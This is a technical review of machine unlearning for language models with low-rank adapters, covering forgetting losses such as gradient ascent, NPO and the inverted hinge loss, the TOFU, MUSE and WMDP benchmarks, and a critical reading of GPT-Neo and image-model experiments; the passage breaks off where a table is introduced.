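# Low-rank adaptation for selective unlearning: why standard LoRA adapters forget poorly, and what changes to their initialisation and training achieve

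## Background: unlearning, low-rank adapters and how forgetting is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Developers want this because language models can repeat phone numbers, email addresses and long passages of copyrighted books from their training text, and some contain knowledge that would help a person build a weapon. The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge the model must keep.

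The surest way to unlearn is to delete the forget set and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and the retrained model is correct by definition because it never had the deleted data. But retraining a large language model is prohibitively expensive, and deletion requests arrive at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who request deletion 31 days apart under European data protection law. The developer has 30 days to act on each request, so one retraining run cannot serve both. Most research therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which briefly trains the existing model further to move it towards what retraining would have produced.

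Even a short training run takes a lot of computation if it updates every weight in a model with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computation by freezing the model's own weights and training a small add-on. It works well for teaching models new tasks, but less well for unlearning. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reported that standard adapters forgot too slowly and damaged knowledge that the model should have kept. It introduced a new forgetting loss and a new way to initialise the adapter, called FILA. Later methods change the initialisation again or constrain the training.

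### The unlearning objective

Approximate unlearning has two aims that pull against each other, and the usual objective simply adds them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, and Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, both write it in this form:

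minimise over θ: L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the trainable weights. L_forget is an average over the forget set that falls as the model forgets, L_retain is an average over the retain set that falls as the model does better on it, and λ sets how much L_retain counts. L_retain is usually the next-token prediction loss or a penalty on drifting from the original model's output probabilities. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

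Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest unlearning method. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Jang, Yoon and colleagues applied it to specific token sequences. Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true text. GA minimises log p instead, which drives p down. But log p has no lower bound. It is about −4.6 when p is 0.01 and about −13.8 when p is one in a million. GA can therefore keep lowering the loss even when the model would already never produce the text.

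GA's updates also don't get weaker as training continues. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that, for a linear classifier, the gradient from an already forgotten example stays about as large as the input itself, so the weights can keep moving away at a steady rate. In their language-model experiments, forgetting improved briefly, then general performance dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. In one run, where the model had to forget 1% of a benchmark's data, GA performed best at the sixth gradient step and then declined drastically.

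Gradient difference (GD) adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to GA. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GD as a baseline and drew one retain example for each forget example, so compute grew only with the size of the forget set. GD tends to protect retained knowledge better than GA alone, but it leaves the forgetting term unchanged. The retain loss cannot go below zero, but the forgetting term can decrease without limit, so the combined loss can too.

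Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, puts the floor in. Write p₀ for the probability that the original model gave to the same answer. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. As p goes to zero this loss approaches zero and stops there. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). At the start p equals p₀ and the weight is 1, so the first step of NPO is the same as the first step of GA. After that the weight fades. Take the common setting β = 0.1 and a 50-token answer, and suppose that training has made each token about 2.7 times (a factor of e) less likely. The probability of the whole answer has then fallen by a factor of e^50, and the weight is about 0.013, which means that this answer has all but dropped out of the training. For logistic regression,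 Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under GA and only with its logarithm under NPO.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two losses and found that GA removed the targeted data more strongly than the loss with the gentler gradient. The inverted hinge loss, which Cha and colleagues introduced, is another attempt to keep the forgetting loss bounded.

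### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model consists of large weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep W fixed and learn a correction to it in factored form:

output = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is a d by r matrix and A is an r by k matrix. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A maps the input to r numbers and B maps those numbers to an output, so the correction can respond to at most r independent directions of the input. The constant α only rescales the correction, and many authors omit the factor and write W + BA.

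An adapter of rank r for a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs has r(n_in + n_out) weights (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × 8192 = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. Training also uses less memory, because common optimisers store running averages for every weight being trained but not for frozen ones. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

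An adapter this small can work only if the change the model needs is itself simple. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that this holds for adaptation to new tasks, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. This evidence about learning tasks does not establish that removing particular memorised text needs equally few directions.

By default, LoRA training starts with B set to zero and A filled with random values. Hu and colleagues draw A from a Gaussian distribution, while Cha and colleagues describe the default as a uniform draw (the "Kaiming" scheme, which scales the values to the size of the layer). Because B is zero in both cases, BA is also zero, so attaching the adapter does not initially change the model's output.

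This initialisation also limits how the adapter can change at first. The gradient for A passes through B, which is zero, so the first step changes only B. After that step, the correction is a learned B multiplied by a random A, so it responds only to r random input directions. At rank 8, in a layer with 4,096 inputs, those are eight directions with no special connection to the forget set. The restriction loosens from the second step, when A begins to change, but it is one reason to think that a better-chosen initialisation could speed up forgetting.

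After training, the developer computes W + BA once and stores the result in place of W. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original.

Cha and colleagues attribute the poor forgetting of standard adapters to a "lack of plasticity", where plasticity means how readily an adapter can make the weight changes that forgetting needs within a given training budget. An adapter that fails in 20 epochs (passes through the forget set) may succeed with more epochs or a higher learning rate, and should then be judged by how much retained knowledge the extra training destroys. In continual learning, "plasticity" instead means a network's ability to keep learning over long sequences of tasks, which it can gradually lose.

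### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Most of the evidence on unlearning with adapters comes from four benchmarks. The Training Data Extraction Challenge and WMDP concern things a model learned in pretraining, and researchers have no retrained copy to compare with. For TOFU and MUSE, researchers first fine-tune the model on the forget set. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that they can also fine-tune a second copy without the forget set, which shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

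The Training Data Extraction Challenge is a collection of 200-token passages from the Pile, a large public text corpus, chosen because they are fairly easy to extract from models trained on it. Jang and colleagues use two metrics to measure forgetting on these passages. Memorisation accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top guess for the next token, given the true text so far, is correct. The 10-gram extraction likelihood is a stricter test of free generation. The model continues the passage from a cutting point, and the score is the share of ten-token runs in the continuation that also occur in the true remainder, averaged over the possible cutting points.

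Memorisation accuracy and extraction likelihood should not fall to zero, since much of any text is predictable. The smallest model Jang and colleagues tested, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, had a memorisation accuracy of 29.94% and an extraction likelihood of 4.99% on 10,000 held-out passages from the Pile. On the passages to forget, it started at 77.4% and 30.9%. They count a passage as forgotten once both of its scores are no higher than the averages on unseen text. For a batch of passages, they apply this rule to the batch average, so a batch can pass even if a few of its passages still score above the thresholds.

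The rule also has no lower limit, so a model that outputs noise satisfies it. Jang and colleagues therefore test the unlearned model on nine classification datasets and four dialogue datasets. Cha and colleagues add its perplexity on held-out Pile text, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary writing (lower is better).

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the most widely used of the four. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning. It consists of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, all written by GPT-4, and the task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data.

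TOFU measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, it has a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. For example, the right answer might be that an author writes historical fiction, and a wrong one that she writes romance. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the right paraphrase, with probabilities corrected for length. A model that knows the author will have a low ratio. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget-set question with both models, then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The p-value of that test is the forget quality. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two distributions.

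Researchers often report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, because these p-values range over many orders of magnitude. The best possible value is 0, and the conventional threshold of 0.05 is about −1.3 on this scale. A log forget quality of −0.4 means a p-value of about 0.4, which is no evidence of a difference from the retrained model. At −11, the p-value is 10^−11 and the unlearned model is clearly distinguishable from the retrained one. Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B model before any unlearning with a copy trained without 10% of the authors, and got a p-value of about 2.4 × 10^−19, or −18.6 on the log scale.

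The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap, so scores for different forget sets are hard to compare. Forgetting 1% of the authors involves 40 questions and forgetting 10% involves 400. If the largest gap between the curves is 0.2 in both cases, the p-value is about 0.4 with 40 questions and about 2 × 10^−7 with 400. The test also detects differences from the retrained model in either direction, whether a model has been pushed too far or has forgotten too little. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the forget quality of GA rose briefly and then fell sharply.

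The other TOFU score, model utility, measures how well the model preserves the knowledge it should keep. It combines three measures: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the generated answer and the reference answer (ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order), and a rescaled truth ratio. Maini and colleagues compute all three on questions about the retained authors, real authors and world facts, and report the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. A single low score reduces this mean sharply. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, model utility is 0.31, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.81.

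WMDP is simpler to score. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, as a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish. Good unlearning lowers accuracy on these questions towards the 25% expected from guessing, while leaving accuracy unchanged on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The MMLU score is needed because a model that unlearning had broken would also score about 25% on WMDP. Li and colleagues argue that a low WMDP score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not show the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

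MUSE uses longer and more natural text. Its News corpus consists of BBC articles divided into forget, retain and held-out sets. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about it, so the model has to forget the novels while keeping facts about their world. The verbatim score is the ROUGE-L overlap between the real continuation of a forget-set passage and the one the model writes when given the opening. The knowledge score is the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers to questions about the text and the correct answers. Utility is the knowledge score on the retain set.

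The privacy score is based on a membership inference attack, which uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. Lee and colleagues measure how well the attack separates the forget set from similar held-out texts, as an area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance. The score is the difference between the unlearned model's AUC and the retrained model's, as a percentage of the retrained model's. In their set-up, an AUC near 0 means that the model's loss on the forget texts is suspiciously low compared with the held-out texts, and an AUC near 1 means that it is suspiciously high. A large negative score therefore suggests too little unlearning, and a large positive score too much. On News, where the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.98 would score about +109. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5 and +5.

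Their results on News show why the scores have to be read together:

| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy | Knowledge, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GD | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

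In the first two columns, the target is the retrained model's score, so zero is too low. GD comes close to the retrained model on forget-set knowledge (31.0 against 33.1), but it loses half of the knowledge it should retain and makes the forget texts look far too strange. NPO retains more knowledge than GD and almost never reproduces the articles' text, but it still answers most of the questions about them that the original model could answer. GA has the best privacy score of the three, just outside the accepted band, but it can no longer answer any questions.

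## Standard LoRA on memorised text: the GPT-Neo experiments

The claim that LoRA lacks the plasticity to forget rests mainly on one experiment by Cha and colleagues. They used three sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They drew 32 passages of 200 tokens at random from the Training Data Extraction Challenge as a forget set, and repeated the draw to make five such sets. The retain set came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the loss was gradient difference (GD).

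The adapters had rank 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each layer of the models has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Cha and colleagues put adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention block and on both matrices of the feed-forward block. At rank 16, the adapters had 1.6% as many weights as the smallest model and 0.7% as many as the largest. The learning rate, which scales each update, was 2 × 10^−4.

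Training stopped once the forget set, checked after every epoch, met Jang and colleagues' thresholds for forgotten text. The thresholds for memorisation accuracy are 29.9%, 33.3% and 34.0%, from the smallest model to the largest. A run that did not meet this stopping rule within 20 epochs counted as a failure.

### Full-parameter training against a rank-16 adapter

The table compares GD on all the model's weights with GD on a rank-16 adapter. Reasoning is the average accuracy on the classification datasets, and Dialogue is the average F1 score (word overlap with reference replies) on the dialogue datasets.

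| Model | Training | Epochs | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Reasoning (%) | Dialogue | Pile perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M | None | – | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| 125M | All weights | 4.6 | 24.9 | 42.4 | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| 125M | LoRA, rank 16 | 8.6 | 20.6 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 129.4 |
| 1.3B | None | – | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.3B | All weights | 12.8 | 30.9 | 48.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
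| 1.3B | LoRA, rank 16 | 19.3 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 9.7 | 31.8 |
| 2.7B | None | – | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| 2.7B | All weights | 8.0 | 28.3 | 51.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| 2.7B | LoRA, rank 16 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |

The 1.3B model gives the cleanest comparison, because both kinds of training ended at nearly the same memorisation accuracy. Full-parameter GD took 12.8 epochs, lowered reasoning accuracy by 1.4 points and slightly improved perplexity. The adapter took 19.3 epochs, lowered reasoning accuracy by 4.8 points and nearly tripled perplexity.

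The average of 19.3 epochs may even make the adapter look better than it is. Runs stop after a whole number of epochs, and five whole numbers cannot average 19.3, though three or four can, so the average probably leaves out at least one forget set. In their plots, Cha and colleagues average only over runs that met the stopping rule, and they report that GD with LoRA failed on some forget sets even at the higher ranks.

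The smallest model (125M) forgot in 8.6 epochs with the adapter and 4.6 without it. Cha and colleagues' claim that standard LoRA fails to forget enough within 20 epochs can therefore only apply to some of their runs. The adapter's more striking effect was the damage it did to the model, as perplexity rose from 17.8 to 129.4 and the dialogue score fell by almost three-quarters. Full-parameter GD was harmful too, tripling perplexity, but the adapter did more damage.

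The extra epochs also use up most of the computation that LoRA saves. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, a LoRA training pass takes slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of a full-parameter pass. At 1.3B the adapter needed 1.5 times as many epochs, which makes the total about equal. At the other two sizes the adapter would have needed more computation than full-parameter training. Cha and colleagues plot standard LoRA as needing much less, so they must be counting differently. The memory saving doesn't depend on the number of epochs.

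### Which layers need adapters

Hu and colleagues had found that adapters on the query and value matrices alone worked well for learning new tasks. Cha and colleagues tested whether this holds for forgetting. They compared rank-32 adapters on the 125M model, placing them on query and value, on all four attention matrices, on the feed-forward block, or on query, value and feed-forward together. Adapters on query and value alone could not meet the stopping rule within 20 epochs. Runs with adapters on the feed-forward block succeeded much more often.

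Adapter size could explain some of this difference. Feed-forward matrices are larger, so at equal rank their adapters have more weights. In this model, they have 2.5 times as many as adapters on the query and value matrices. But adapters on all four attention matrices also succeeded less often than the feed-forward adapters, even though they have 80% as many weights.

The same pattern appears when adapters learn. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with rank-256 adapters on attention (250 million weights) and with rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward blocks (240 million weights), and the feed-forward adapters learned better. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward adapters did not help further. So a study that puts LoRA only on query and value matrices, as much early work did, will understate how well adapters can learn and unlearn. The comparison in the table doesn't have this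 flaw, though full-parameter GD could still update weights that the adapters could not, such as the token embeddings and the attention key and output matrices.

### Why the first step is a poor one

An adapter starts with random directions, so it loses most of the gradient at the first step. The derivation below is for plain gradient descent, and Cha and colleagues did not measure the quantities involved in their runs.

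Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W with k columns, and let η be the learning rate. Full-parameter training changes W by −ηG in its first step. With an adapter, the matrix in use is W + BA (leaving out the constant α/r), and the chain rule gives

gradient for B = GAᵀ

gradient for A = BᵀG

Since B starts at zero, only B moves at first. It becomes −ηGAᵀ, so the first change to the matrix in use is

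BA = −ηGAᵀA

This is the full-parameter step multiplied by AᵀA. The r rows of A are random, so when r is much smaller than k, they are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and AᵀA is close to a constant times the projection onto their span. The first LoRA step therefore keeps the part of the gradient that lies in the span of r random input directions and discards the rest.

On average, a random r-dimensional subspace of a k-dimensional space captures a fraction r/k of a fixed vector's squared norm. GPT-Neo 125M has a width of 768, so at rank 16 the first step keeps 16/768, or about 2%, of the gradient's squared norm. At rank 32 it keeps about 4%. For the larger models, with widths of 2,048 and 2,560, rank 16 keeps less than 1%.

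LoRA does not have to forget fifty times more slowly, however, because a higher learning rate can restore the length of the step, and optimisers such as AdamW rescale small gradients. Thinking Machines found that the start of the learning curve was the same at every rank. They attributed this to the factor α/r, which makes the expected first change to W independent of r.

A higher learning rate can't restore the direction of the full-parameter step. For the first LoRA step to reduce the loss as much as the full-parameter step would, to a first approximation, its change to W must be about seven times as large (√(768/16) for rank 16 and width 768).

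The surplus also affects other text. If a single forget-set token gives the layer an input x, and an unrelated input x′ is at right angles to x, the full-parameter step changes the layer's output for x but not for x′. LoRA projects both inputs onto random directions, after which they are no longer at right angles, so its step changes the output for x′ too. The change is typically 1/√r the size of the change for x, with a random sign. That is a quarter at rank 16 and a half at rank 4. These fractions illustrate the effect but don't predict its size, because real inputs share many features and the gradient averages over thousands of tokens. The retain loss can correct the disturbance only where it affects the WikiText examples.

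### How slow forgetting turns into damage

According to Thinking Machines, updates to A have almost no effect while B is small, but their effect grows as B grows, so the effective learning rate rises during training even if the nominal rate is constant.

For ordinary training this is mostly harmless, because the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum. Gradient ascent has no minimum to approach, so a LoRA run with GD can start slowly and be moving fastest when it reaches the forgetting threshold, which the stopping rule checks only once per epoch. The final scores fit this account at two of the three sizes. With adapters, the 125M and 2.7B models ended at memorisation accuracies of 20.6% and 20.4%, against thresholds of 29.9% and 34.0%. Full-parameter training overshot by less. Part of the extra damage in those rows therefore comes from forgetting more than the rule required.

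The stopping rule makes the problem worse because it averages over passages. When Jang and colleagues removed ten single passages from GPT-Neo 1.3B in separate runs, some took longer to forget than others. In a batch of 32, GA keeps updating the model on passages it has already forgotten until the slower ones bring the average down. Longer runs add more of these unnecessary updates.

Overshoot and a long tail of passages that are hard to forget also occur without adapters. At 1.3B, the adapter did not overshoot but still did far more harm than full-parameter training. The misdirected part of the update is a more natural explanation for that harm.

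Cha and colleagues report that raising the learning rate instead of adding epochs also reduced reasoning and dialogue ability. This is plausible, because larger steps disturb unrelated inputs more and make overshoot worse. However, they give no separate figures for those runs, so readers cannot tell whether the increase they tried was moderate or drastic.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that, in ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA adds a few strong new directions to the weight matrices, and that these account for most of the earlier knowledge the model loses. Shrinking them repaired much of the loss on pretraining text, with little effect on the new task. The damage from unlearning may have the same source, but shrinking these directions might also bring back the forgotten passages.

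### LoRA's reputation for restraint

These results were a surprise, because LoRA was known for doing little damage to a model's existing abilities. The best evidence for this at the time came from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using full-parameter training and adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. "Forgets" in their title means the accidental loss of abilities the model already had.

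At low rank, the adapters learned less than full-parameter training did. After four epochs of training on programming questions and answers, the rank-16 model solved 35.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, and the rank-64 model solved 41.7%. Full-parameter training peaked at 49.7%, and rank 256 matched it. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code, however, the rank-256 model solved 22.4%, against 26.3% for full-parameter training. The adapters also preserved more of what the model could already do. After the same 20 billion tokens, average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science was 61.7% with the rank-256 adapter and 54.5% with full-parameter training.

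Cha and colleagues had hypothesised that this restraint would help unlearning by stabilising GA and protecting retained knowledge. The adapter unlearned slowly, as the earlier study would suggest, but it damaged retained knowledge more than full-parameter training did.

The figures above compare models after a given amount of training, when an adapter has usually changed the model less, whereas the GPT-Neo experiment compares models once they have forgotten enough, however long that takes. When Biderman and colleagues compared how much earlier ability the models had lost for a given score on the new task, LoRA tended to have the better trade-off for code and full-parameter training for mathematics. So LoRA's advantage in preserving earlier abilities may largely disappear when it has to reach the same target as full-parameter training.

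Biderman and colleagues also examined how full-parameter training changes the weights. In the runs on raw code, capturing 90% of the variance in the change took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than adapters usually have. This would explain why low-rank adapters fall behind on such data, but they note that a low-rank solution may exist even if full-parameter training does not find it. Training on 20 billion tokens of code is also a very different task from removing 32 passages.

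### What the GPT-Neo experiment isolates

"Lack of plasticity" describes the result, which could have at least five causes: the rank, the starting values, the loss, the learning rate and the choice of layers. Switching from full-parameter GD to LoRA GD changes several of these at once, and only some of the other runs separate them.

The layer test is a clean comparison, at least on the smallest model. Cha and colleagues made two more clean comparisons at a fixed rank, which show that the loss and the initialisation both matter. Replacing GA with the inverted hinge loss reduced the damage, and replacing random initialisation with FILA reduced the number of epochs needed under GD. But a FILA adapter also starts with a non-zero B, which lets A learn from the first step, so its speed may not come entirely from better-chosen directions.

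Garg et al. (2025) also point to the loss as a separate problem. In *Stable Forgetting*, they describe severe instability when LoRA is trained with gradient difference, and they trace it to the cross-entropy term, which is the log-probability in GA.

The evidence on rank is weaker. GD still failed on some forget sets at rank 32, which suggests that a modest increase in rank does not solve the problem. But Cha and colleagues tested no rank above 32, and Biderman and colleagues needed rank 256 to match full-parameter training on programming questions. Using a single learning rate for all ranks also complicates the comparison, because the best rate changes with rank, according to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*. This effect may be small between ranks 4 and 32, since Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between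 ranks 4 and 512.

A shortage of trainable weights is an unlikely cause. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that a network can store about two bits per weight, and they find that LoRA matches full-parameter training until the data exceed the adapter's capacity. A rank-16 adapter on GPT-Neo 125M has about two million weights, enough for roughly four million bits. The forget set has 6,400 tokens, which come to about 100,000 bits even at 16 bits per token, enough to identify any token in the vocabulary. The estimate is for storing information, and removing it could be harder, but the adapter has about 40 times the capacity needed to store the forget set.

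The biggest gap in the experiment is the learning rate. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate in every condition, across 14 Llama and Qwen models, and found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as full-parameter training. Its preliminary figure for runs of less than about 100 updates is 15 times. Biderman and colleagues had also found a factor of about ten. Thinking Machines warns in its developer guide, *LoRA Primer*, that people often keep their old rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

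Cha and colleagues give one learning rate, 2 × 10^−4, for the whole experiment, but it may not apply to every row of their results. Their full-parameter figures for plain GA, including the number of epochs, match those that Jang and colleagues had published earlier using a rate of 5 × 10^−5. The full-parameter GD runs could have used either rate. So LoRA's rate was probably between one and four times the full-parameter rate, well short of ten times.

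The runs were also short. Jang and colleagues put the whole forget set into each batch, so one epoch was one update. If Cha and colleagues did the same, their limit of 20 epochs allowed only 20 updates, which gave B very little time to grow from zero.

In a classification experiment, poorly chosen preset learning rates hurt LoRA much more than full-parameter training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on recognising unsafe prompts, with preset rates that already differed by a factor of ten. Both rates were four times too high, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for full-parameter training and by 3.4 points for LoRA.

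A badly chosen learning rate could explain much of LoRA's slowness on GPT-Neo. It less clearly explains the damage, because a higher rate would disturb the model more as well as speed up forgetting. Settling this would require searching over learning rates for both methods and comparing the retained abilities of models that had forgotten equally well.

### Other language-model comparisons

Later results on language models don't all agree with the GPT-Neo experiment. *DualOptim+* (2026) tested rank-8 adapters for a Llama 2 model on TOFU. LoRA fell further behind full-parameter unlearning as the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the benchmark's fictional authors. But when a single update combined the forget and retain losses, full-parameter training often erased too much of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, and LoRA substantially reduced this damage.

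The fine-tuning literature would predict this pattern of weaker forgetting and less damage. The losses may explain the difference. *DualOptim+* used one loss that trains the model to answer "I don't know" and another that trains it to spread probability evenly over possible tokens. Both have a lowest value, which GA's loss lacks. *DualOptim+* attributes the widening gap to the limited freedom of a low-rank update, though it tested only rank 8 in that comparison.

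*LUNE* (2025) goes further, reporting that adapters fine-tuned with negative examples outperformed training all the weights. The adapters forgot more successfully, resisted adversarial prompts better, kept more general ability and leaked less to membership inference attacks. The comparison was designed to support a LoRA-based method, and the evidence would be stronger with separately tuned learning rates. Even so, it is evidence against any general rule that low rank prevents a language model from forgetting.

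### Forgetting with adapters in image models

Results on image models have been more favourable. Mittal (2024), in *LoRA Unlearns More and Retains More (Student Abstract)*, tried to remove one class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, from two classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. Mittal trained each model further on the other nine classes, without a forgetting loss. The proposed method, PruneLoRA, first deletes half of the weights in selected layers and then trains an adapter on the pruned model.

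The table gives results after five epochs. Forgetting is the share of images from the removed class that the model now misclassifies, and test accuracy is measured on new images from the other nine classes.

| Model | Method | Forgetting (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Retrained | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-50 | All weights | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| ResNet-50 | LoRA | 97.2 | 95.0 |
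| ResNet-50 | PruneLoRA | 99.8 | 95.2 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 100.0 | 84.9 |
| Vision transformer | All weights | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Vision transformer | LoRA | 87.7 | 85.3 |
| Vision transformer | PruneLoRA | 100.0 | 85.5 |

The paper's title holds only partly for PruneLoRA on the transformer, since full-parameter training had already reached 100% forgetting. Standard LoRA retained more than full-parameter training but forgot less. On the transformer, it had reached only 95.6% forgetting after ten epochs, and pruning was needed to close the gap.

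Mittal also used one learning rate, 10^−3, for every method. If that rate suits an adapter, it is probably much too high for training all the weights, which would explain why the full-parameter models lost accuracy even on the classes they were training on. The single rate may therefore have favoured LoRA here, whereas a shared or nearly shared rate may have put it at a disadvantage in the GPT-Neo experiment.

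Datta and Alam (2025), in *Erase to Retain*, used adapters on medical images. Their main model, a U-Net, outlines skin lesions or retinal blood vessels. They put rank-8 adapters on the decoder (the half of the network that draws the outline), which left 2.9% of the weights trainable, and chose 10% of the training images at random as the forget set. They trained the model to mark everything in those images as background, while staying accurate and close to the original model on the rest.

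Performance is measured by the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the true one exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. On skin lesions, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.63 for the forget set, but also from 0.93 to 0.77 for the retain set. Forgetting was more selective on retinal vessels. With one expert's outlines as the reference, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.64 for the forget set and only from 0.85 to 0.83 for the retain set. However, that dataset has just 28 images, so the forget set can't have had more than two or three.

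A lower score on the forget set also doesn't necessarily mean better unlearning. The forgotten images were a random sample, so a model that had never seen them should do about as well on them as on any new image. The original vessel model scored 0.70 on its validation images, but the unlearned model scored only 0.64 on the forget set. Unlearning had trained the model to do worse on those particular images, which retraining without them would not have done.

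Datta and Alam's test on classifying skin lesions came closer to the right target. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 87.0% to 64.1%, near the original model's 61.9% on test images, while accuracy on the retain set rose from 83.9% to 90.6%. Test accuracy fell to 55.9%. They did not run full-parameter training for comparison, so their results can show that an adapter is able to forget, but not whether it forgets better or worse.

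Both image tasks are probably easier for an adapter than forgetting memorised text. To remove a class, a model only has to stop predicting one of ten classes, and changing a single output direction can achieve most of that. Marking everything as background is also a simple response, the same for every image to be forgotten, and the loss used to train it has a minimum. A GPT-Neo model had to change its predictions at thousands of positions in 32 unrelated passages, while still being able to predict the same words in all other text.

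## How LoKU works: a bounded forgetting loss and a Fisher-weighted start

Cha and colleagues proposed Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning (LoKU) to change two features of the GPT-Neo runs that looked fixable without giving up LoRA. Gradient ascent (GA) has no minimum, so LoKU replaces it with the inverted hinge loss (IHL). A standard adapter starts with random directions, so LoKU replaces that start with FILA, which moves part of the model's own weights into the adapter before training. The rest is ordinary gradient difference, with equal weight on the forget and retain losses.

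### The inverted hinge loss

To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If y_v is the logit of token v, its probability is

p_v = exp(y_v) / Σ_u exp(y_u)

GA lowers the logit of the true token and raises all the others. In *Towards Robust and Cost-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the LoKU paper, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) object that the loss can fall without limit, that the update spreads over a very large vocabulary, and that raising the logits of tokens that don't fit the text makes the model write worse.

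IHL concentrates on a single replacement. At each position in a forget-set text, let p be the probability of the true next token and q the probability of its strongest competitor, meaning the most likely token other than the true one. The loss is

L_IHL = 1 + p − q

Cha and colleagues also take the maximum of this and zero, which has no effect because q cannot exceed 1. The loss is 2 when the model assigns probability 1 to the true token and 0 when it assigns probability 1 to the competitor.

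The gradient on the logits follows from two facts about softmax. Raising a token's own logit changes its probability at the rate p_v(1 − p_v), and raising another token's logit u changes it at the rate −p_v p_u. Applying these to p and to q and subtracting gives

true token: p(1 − p + q)

strongest competitor: −q(1 − q + p)

any other token v: p_v(q − p)

For GA, the gradient is 1 − p on the true token and −p_v on every other token. Training subtracts the gradient, so a positive entry lowers its token's logit and a negative entry raises it. The entries always sum to zero.

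The table gives these values at three stages of forgetting. The last column is the sum of the gradients of all tokens other than the true one and its competitor.

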